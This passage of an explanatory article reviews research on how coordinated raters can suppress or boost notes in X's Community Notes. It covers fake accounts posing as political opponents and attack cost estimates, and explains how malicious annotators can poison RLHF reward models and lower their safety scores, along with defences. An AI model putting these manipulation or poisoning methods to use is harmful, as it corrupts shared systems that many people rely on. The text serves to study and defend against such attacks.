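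For example, suppose μ is 0.17, as on the real data. Rosa has an intercept of 0.05 and a factor of 0.6, while note A has an intercept of 0.30 and a factor of 0.4. Her predicted rating for note A is 0.17 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. Sam has the same intercept as Rosa but a factor of −0.6, so his predicted rating is 0.28. Note B has an intercept of 0.50 and a factor of 0.1. Rosa's predicted rating for it is 0.78, almost the same as for note A, but Sam's is 0.66.

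Only note B qualifies for publication. The basic rule requires a note intercept above 0.40 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. It does not use the predictions for Rosa and Sam.

The rule uses a note's intercept because it measures the support that raters' viewpoints can't explain. With the raters' numbers held fixed, fitting a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' factors. The slope is the note's factor, and the height of the line at zero, after subtracting the global mean and the raters' intercepts, is the note's intercept. The table applies the formula to 100 raters who have intercepts of zero and factors of either 0.5 or −0.5.

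| Ratings | Share helpful | Note intercept | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful, all from one side | 100% | 0.35 | No |
| 90 helpful from one side, 10 not helpful from the other | 90% | 0.32 | No |
| 40 of 50 helpful from each side | 80% | 0.55 | Yes |
| 50 of 50 helpful from each side | 100% | 0.72 | Yes |

A note qualifies with 80% approval on both sides, but not with unanimous approval on only one. Adding a hundred supporters from the same side would leave the one-sided note's intercept at 0.35, so a one-sided campaign can't succeed by numbers alone, although it could in a simple vote.

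Community Notes estimates viewpoints only to subtract their effect, and everyone sees the same result, whereas a per-annotator model would keep the separate predictions for Rosa and Sam. It also doesn't take a vote among modelled annotators, so an account directly affects only the notes it has rated. The factorisation doesn't use a note's text, so it can't score a note that nobody has rated.

### When raters vote down good notes

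There is no agreed list of the notes that deserve publication, so real ratings can't be used to measure how often the algorithm is wrong. Truong and colleagues instead generated ratings from the algorithm's own formula, so they knew every note's true intercept and factor, and ran X's public code on those ratings. Each main dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread among notes and raters roughly as in the real data.

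Some of the simulated raters were "bad", meaning they rated most notes honestly but voted down notes that deserved publication. Indiscriminate bad raters voted down any good note, while coordinated ones voted down only good notes on one side of the viewpoint scale, like partisans who want to keep corrections off their own side's posts.

Once indiscriminate bad raters made up about 12% of all raters and misrated every good note, all the notes that the system published were bad. Coordinated bad raters had to make up about 20% to suppress all the good notes on the side they targeted, and they had almost no effect on the other side's good notes. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to about 1%.

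A filter that X adds to the factorisation partly explains this. According to Community Notes' documentation page *Contributor Scores*, a second round of scoring includes only people with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. In effect, about two thirds of a person's ratings have to match the status that the algorithm gave the notes. In the simulation, the filter worked well against moderate numbers of bad raters. At about 12%, however, they had shifted the consensus it compared them with, so their ratings no longer looked wrong. Dawid and Skene's method can fail in a similar way when colluding annotators determine what counts as the truth.

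Coordinated bad raters may have needed larger numbers because the viewpoint term absorbed some of the damage, since someone who votes down only one side's notes looks like a partisan of the other side. They also falsified only about half as many ratings as indiscriminate bad raters, which gave them less influence on the overall consensus. The simulation doesn't separate these explanations.

The 20% figure assumes that honest raters are not strongly polarised and rate notes from both sides. In less favourable combinations of polarisation and selective rating, bad raters making up 5% of the total were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Even without any bad raters, the algorithm left roughly 40% or more of the good notes unpublished in most conditions, compared with 1.3% in a smaller test in which all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes. Missing ratings probably cause much of this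 problem.

Controlling 20% of raters would be hard, because X's data include about 1.15 million raters and an attacker would need about 230,000 accounts. But the simulation assigned bad raters to notes at random, whereas real ones can all rate the same note.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy reached helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about 24 hours the note lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other appeals about Community Notes from that channel and one other.

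Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the number of published notes from one side. That would require a way to tell which side a note belongs to without relying on the algorithm's own estimates of viewpoint, which can be inaccurate and become less accurate when there are bad raters.

### Giving less weight to raters who ignore quality

After subtracting leniency and viewpoint, the standard algorithm gives every rater's remaining opinion the same weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose learning one more number for each rater, her quality sensitivity ρ_u:

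r̂_un = μ + i_u + ρ_u i_n + f_u f_n

The standard algorithm is the special case in which ρ_u is 1 for everybody. If a rater's ratings depend only on her viewpoint, or on nothing at all, ρ_u should fall towards zero. Let d_un be her rating minus μ, i_u and f_u f_n. With the viewpoint terms held fixed, the note's intercept is

i_n = Σ_u ρ_u d_un / (Σ_u ρ_u² + λ)

This is a form of reliability weighting, but it first removes the differences in ratings that viewpoint explains. A strong partisan can keep her full weight as long as her ratings also respond to the quality of the notes.

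Goyal and colleagues found that, on the real data, the simpler method of trusting the raters whom the model predicts best would give the most weight to ideologically extreme raters, because the viewpoint term already explains nearly all of their ratings. It would also give high weight to people who always click the same answer, because they are easy to predict too.

The team tested the method on 45 million ratings that about 412,000 people gave to about 365,000 notes in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Quality sensitivity seems fairly stable. When the researchers randomly split each person's ratings in half and estimated quality sensitivity from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only at 0.41 across all raters. In the full model, the typical rater's weight hardly changed, while the lowest 1% counted for less than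 half as much as before.

For notes that eventually attracted at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. Faster scoring matters because false posts spread quickly. But accuracy here means closeness to each model's own later estimate, so a model that converged quickly on a wrong estimate would also score well. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on synthetic ratings with known note quality. With 30% bad raters, the new method lowered the standardised squared error from 0.194 to 0.143.

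To simulate a coordinated attack, they formed 100 groups of real raters with established records, each from one side of the viewpoint scale. They then added "not helpful" ratings from each group to highly rated notes on the other side. The table shows how much less the targeted notes' scores moved under the new method.

| Raters in each group | Reduction in squared movement | Approximate reduction in distance |
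|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% | 4% |
| 20 | 28.9% | 16% |
| 40 | 38.8% | 22% |
| 80 | 31.4% | 17% |

The last column takes the square root because squaring makes the protection look larger. The scores still moved more than three quarters as far as they did under the standard algorithm. These figures don't measure how many notes would have lost helpful status.

The attackers in this test already had an established weight from their ordinary ratings. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the ratings of 1,000 people with ones that were purely partisan, random or always "helpful". Those people's weights averaged 0.475, compared with about 1 for honest raters. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that any reputation system gives attackers a reason to build up a reputation, and suggest studying a version that gives more weight to recent behaviour.

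### Opponents who are not really opponents

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes for X, examined attackers who exploit the viewpoint term. A rater's factor summarises the account's past ratings, which its owner controls. Someone with several accounts can give them the rating histories of people who disagree with each other, then use them all to support the same note. The factorisation counts this as agreement across a political divide.

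The example with raters at 0.5 and −0.5 shows why this is effective. If 90 people from one side rate a note as helpful and nobody else rates it, its intercept is 0.35. Ten more helpful ratings from the same side leave the intercept unchanged, but ten from accounts that appear to belong to the other side raise it to 0.61, well above the threshold. Bridging therefore gives fake accounts much more influence when they appear to come from the opposing side.

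In a simulation on X's public data, 100 controlled accounts obtained factors spread between −0.4 and 0.4. The team then estimated how many added ratings would lift each note less than two weeks old over the threshold. The table gives the share of these notes that would need fewer than ten.

| Note's intercept before the attack | Attackers' factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' factors from −1 to 1 |
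|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is that attackers could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. This assumes that attackers can obtain any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure is 7.0% for the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached. "Lower-quality" refers to the algorithm's score, so some of these notes may be accurate but had not yet won enough support.

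Attackers could use the same approach to push a published note below the threshold. In unusual cases, it is mathematically possible for a "not helpful" rating to raise a note's score. If a note's supporters are all clustered on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the fitted line so that it is higher at zero.

Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, mostly for maintaining the accounts, if the factorisation were the only defence. They made these calculations on stored data, without manipulating the live site. On the live site, a note that gains helpful status attracts more ratings, and honest raters might vote it down again. But their method of choosing ratings was approximate, so a better attack might need fewer ratings.

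New accounts create a related problem. The penalty on f_u pulls a new rater's factor towards zero, so she looks neutral until she has rated enough notes. Goyal and colleagues point out that neutral raters have the most effect on a note's quality score. Per-annotator models protect newcomers poorly from attackers, and in Community Notes an attacker may also benefit from being a newcomer. X's minimum of ten ratings limits this but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can submit ten ratings.

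False viewpoints would probably do less harm when a model only predicts each person's own labels than when a developer uses the learned profiles to decide whose agreement counts, for example by giving each cluster of like-minded annotators one vote.

### Safeguards beyond the factorisation

X has deployed a countermeasure that Selvam and colleagues developed alongside this research. Attackers need to rate the notes they have chosen, but X also asks contributors to rate notes through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. The countermeasure recalculates each note's score from these requested ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note cannot appear as helpful.

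An attacker would then need accounts among the people X asks. The team estimates that if X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, the attack would require 100 times as many accounts. As they describe it, the check can only block a note. It wouldn't restore a note that a campaign had voted down, and voting notes down was the threat in Truong and colleagues' simulation and in the Telegram case.

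Community Notes already had other safeguards. One looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and may drop their ratings or recalculate the scores without them. It works better against a long campaign than a single attack, because attackers who use the same accounts on many notes are easier to detect. A second safeguard recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but false opponents satisfy that rule by design.

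Selvam and colleagues' percentages cover only the factorisation, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against the complete system. Truong and colleagues' thresholds have a similar limit because they come from simulated ratings, which lack much of the information X could use to detect abuse, such as the tags raters attach to explain their ratings.

Stronger protection can harm honest contributors. Raters already have to verify a phone number, and stricter identity checks would exclude some of them. Describing each rater's viewpoint with several numbers instead of one might make agreement harder to fake, but the algorithm could then look for agreement across differences in tone or humour instead of politics. X could also raise the threshold for publication or require more ratings, but this would delay accurate notes too. Published notes already take 26 hours on average to appear.

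## Does the approach work for the human preferences that train language models?

Developers also train language models on many people's judgements, usually by asking annotators which of two answers to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A malicious annotator who shifts the reward model can therefore change what the language model writes for everyone.

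Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when they are equal and 88% when u(a) is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

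### One score for everybody

Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A reward model trained on their pooled choices scores short answers 0.41 higher, which predicts that any annotator will choose the short answer 60% of the time. This is wrong for every annotator, because each makes the same choice every time. The language model then learns to write short answers for everybody. The data and the scores would be the same if the 40% were attackers.

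Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", information that affects the choice but never reaches the reward model. They proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, a pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

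Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose a prompt about a political dispute has three possible answers, one balanced, one slanted and one off-topic. Sixty annotators rank them in that order. The other 40 prefer the slanted answer, then the balanced one, then the off-topic one. The table shows what happens if those 40 falsely rank the balanced answer last.

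| Answer | Borda count, everyone honest | Borda count, 40 misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Slanted | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 0.20 |

The slanted answer now has the highest score, although 60% of annotators still prefer the balanced one. The other 40% caused this by lying about a comparison that did not include the slanted answer.

The Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including the information raises a low-income student's benefit by 10 points and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. If 20% of users have low incomes, including it gains 1.2 points per user on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour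 leaving it out, so the reward model learns to prefer answers without it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that feedback often comes from ordinary users, some of whom may be hostile. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that falsifying a small share of preferences can substantially lower a reward model's safety score.

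### A reward model that adapts to the user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the reward model a second input, a vector z that describes the user:

P(a preferred to b | z) = exp(r(a, z)) / (exp(r(a, z)) + exp(r(b, z)))

The methods described earlier learn a separate embedding for each annotator during training. Variational preference learning (VPL) instead calculates a user's vector z from a few of their comparisons, between two and eight in the language experiments. A language model converts each comparison into numbers, and an encoder combines these into a probability distribution over possible values of z. A small network then uses a value drawn from this distribution to score new answers. A penalty in the loss keeps the distribution close to a starting point shared by all users unless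 the user's choices justify moving it.

This reduces the cold start problem, because a newcomer only has to answer a few questions. The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2 predicted the user's choice correctly.

| Dataset | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, only comparisons on which users disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user | 49.8% | 74.8% |
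| UltraFeedback, four kinds of user | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With Llama 2, a larger model, VPL reached 76.4% for two kinds of user, against 47.2% for the pooled model.

All of these users were simulated. In UltraFeedback, for instance, one kind of user always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. The researchers also removed the comparisons on which all users agreed. With two kinds of user, they disagree on every comparison that remains, so a pooled model can hardly do better than chance. The gain of 25 points would be smaller on data where people often agree. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a large, realistic dataset of diverse users' preferences.

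Real users also differ in more than two or four ways. Eight choices between two answers can produce at most 256 patterns, which is plenty for identifying one of four types but few for describing a person's opinions on politics, religion, humour and medical advice.

Poddar and colleagues tested robustness by reversing some of the answers the trained model uses to calculate z. VPL still beat the pooled model with 25% reversed, but did no better with 50% reversed, because the answers then contained no information about the user. The test reversed answers only after training, so it doesn't show whether malicious annotators in the training data would harm other people's reward models. They could, in principle, because their comparisons help train the encoder and scoring network that everyone shares.

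Other personalised reward models limit how people can differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind RLHF, describes a model by Lee and colleagues that combines information about the annotator with a low-rank matrix of coefficients. The low rank means that preferences vary along only a few shared directions, such as formality or length, so the model needs less data from each person. An attacker whose preferences don't fit those directions would probably be harder to isolate, because the model couldn't represent her false choices as her own preferences.

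### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an annotator

Several RLHF methods apply reliability weighting to comparisons. They use one reward function for all annotators and learn only a reliability number for each. They multiply the difference between the two responses' reward scores by this number, so that a reliable annotator is expected to usually choose the higher-scoring response and an unreliable one to choose almost at random.

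Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested such a method with adversarial annotators. Their model, TriTrust-PBRL, predicts that annotator k prefers a to b with probability

σ(α_k (R(a) − R(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here R is the shared reward and α_k is the annotator's trust value, which can be negative. If a scores 2 points more than b, an annotator with a trust value of 1 chooses a over b 88% of the time, one with a value of 0 does so half the time, and one with a value of −1 does so 12% of the time. During training, a preference for b from the annotator with a value of −1 therefore counts as evidence for a.

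As with Dawid and Skene's method, reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value fits the data equally well. Training starts with all rewards at zero and all annotators weighted equally, so the larger group of annotators determines the signs. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method learned the correct signs about 99% of the time. On four simulated robot-control tasks, it outperformed both standard training and two methods that look for unreliable comparisons without using annotators' identities. This is some evidence that knowing who made each comparison helps against people who consistently give wrong answers.

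It is weaker evidence for language models, where people can have good reasons to disagree. In the example about answer length, the method would probably give negative trust values to the 40% who prefer detail and count their choices as votes for short answers. A personalised reward model would keep the two preferences apart. A single trust value also can't describe an annotator who answers honestly except on one subject. The 2026 review raises a similar objection to reliability scores in general, because the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead lets reliability depend on context and learns it together with the reward.

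These methods also need to know who made each choice, which preference datasets don't always record. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and uses it to control how strongly their choices affect training. It uses two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Only MultiPref identifies the annotators, so for HelpSteer2 the researchers used each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for identity, which they warn may add noise. Position would be a poor way to isolate an attacker, since the same position can belong to different people.

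### Correcting single comparisons

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid the need for identities. Their method, R3M, adds a separate correction δ_i to each comparison i:

P(the recorded choice) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ_i)

If a choice looks very unlikely given the current scores, the model can explain it with a large δ_i instead of changing the scores. The loss includes a penalty of λ|δ_i|, which keeps most corrections at exactly zero. For fixed scores, the best correction is

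δ_i = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Suppose λ is 0.6 and someone chooses an answer that the model gave only a 5% chance of being chosen. The correction is then 2.54, which raises the predicted probability to 40%. In ordinary training, a comparison changes the scores in proportion to 1 minus its predicted probability, which is 0.95 here. With the correction, this factor is 0.60, and it can never exceed λ. Like the limit on gradients described for text classifiers, R3M therefore weakens a suspicious comparison without removing it. A smaller λ would give more protection, but below 0.5 it would also weaken comparisons to which the model gives even odds.

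In theory, R3M can learn the reward about as accurately as it would from clean data if the number of corrupted comparisons grows more slowly than the dataset. An attacker who supplies a constant 5% of all comparisons breaks this condition, so the error bound stops shrinking as the dataset grows.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with several kinds of error in the comparisons. The most damaging kind reversed the comparisons with the clearest right answer. The table shows the robots' performance, where 1 matches the performance achieved with the true reward. Each cell gives the result for standard training first and R3M second.

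| Comparisons reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| About 13% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M was usually the better of the two methods, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. When a quarter of the comparisons were reversed, neither method was of much use.

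For language, the team combined R3M with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Llama 2 and used another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to compare its answers with those it gave before preference training. On ordinary dialogue data, Claude judged the R3M model's answers better 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for standard DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. Removing doubtful comparisons and retraining did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but much worse on dialogue (55.1%), and required twice as much training.

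R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues interpret these as noisy labels, and Claude agreed with them less often than with the others. But some may have been sincere minority preferences, which are just as unlikely under a model with one reward for everybody. R3M again beat standard DPO when the team reversed random labels in the language data, but random errors are easier to resist than a targeted campaign.

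R3M doesn't use annotators' identities, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading her comparisons over many accounts. But if one account made 200 suspicious choices about the same politician, R3M would treat them as unrelated, while a per-annotator model could detect a pattern.

### Few labels per person and one model for all

Per-annotator models are harder to apply to preference data than to a dataset such as GoEmotions. A comparison may have only one label, so the developer can't check an annotator against other people who saw the same two answers. Average kappa and AART's contrastive loss need this overlap. TriTrust-PBRL and most other per-annotator designs don't, because they can compare people indirectly through the shared model. However, this makes them depend more on the part of the model that attackers can influence.

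If many people each give a handful of comparisons, the model also has far less evidence about each person than it had in text classification, where a couple of hundred labels per annotator helped. VPL worked with a few comparisons per user, but it only had to identify which of a few simulated types each user belonged to.

Developers usually release one language model to everyone, so they still have to merge the personal rewards into a single decision. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if annotators misreport their preferences to influence that decision. They examined two existing methods for people with diverse preferences, one that maximises average satisfaction and one that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off person. Annotators can sometimes gain by lying under either method, so neither is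 strategyproof. For the method based on averages, they proved that a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the model almost arbitrarily bad.

A classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof method, which fully protects against misreported preferences, must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two outcomes. With k annotators, such a method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, or 1% with 100 annotators.

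Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates a separate reward for each annotator, described by a list of coefficients, and merges these rewards robustly by taking the median of each coefficient across annotators. It then chooses the language model's behaviour by assuming the least favourable values consistent with the data.

The guarantees assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently. They also require a lot of data from each person. One term in the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons from each, so if the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant. Preference data from a large crowd tend to include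 many annotators but few comparisons from each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field.

### Preferences that a model should not satisfy

A developer could avoid merging by training a separate model on each user's own reward. Kraus and Kroll argue that if users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and evaluate it on judgements that represent those users. Personal rewards would let low-income students read about grants without bothering anyone else. People who only want better answers for themselves would also lose a motive for lying, since lying would mostly make those answers worse.

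The main objection is that a malicious user would get a model fitted to her wishes. If she prefers instructions for hurting someone to a refusal, an accurate personal reward model gives the instructions a higher score. Even if the defence protects other people's models from her attack, it produces a harmful model for her. A personal content filter carries less of this risk, because it only shows her posts that already exist. A language model can help her harm people who never used it, and whose preferences no reward model has recorded.

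Poddar and colleagues suggest that a personalised model could refuse to answer when it is still uncertain about the user's preferences. This might catch confused or contradictory requests, but a malicious user can leave the model with little uncertainty by answering the initial questions consistently.

Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the students in the Pell Grant example, but it has a similar problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A comparison records only what someone chose, and a person in desperate need can make the same choice as a person who wants to do harm.

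Separating the questions that annotators answer may be more useful here than separating the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
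|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and judges it by a value near the bottom of that range. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide range, so it loses to a safe one more often. Nobody in this test labelled maliciously. Attackers who kept marking refusals as the worse answer could presumably widen the range for refusals too, and cancel some of the benefit.

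If the developer knows which question the annotator was answering in each comparison, she can train a separate safety score and use it for everyone. Suppose a harmful answer has a shared safety score of −5, a malicious user's personal score for it is +8, and a refusal scores 0 on everything. The harmful answer's total is +3, so it ranks above the refusal. If the developer limits personal scores to between −2 and +2, the harmful answer's total can't rise above −3, and the refusal ranks higher whatever the user prefers. Tone, length and level of detail could still vary from person to person.

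The shared safety score is also a pooled model and has all the same weaknesses. But a developer with a written policy on harmful answers can treat many safety judgements as right or wrong, so test questions, vetted annotators and reliability weighting work better for these judgements than for questions of taste. Some cases will remain disputed, such as how frankly a model should discuss drug doses with someone who says she will take the drug anyway. In these cases, a single safety score overrides sincere dissenters as well as attackers, and the developer has to decide how many such cases the score should cover.
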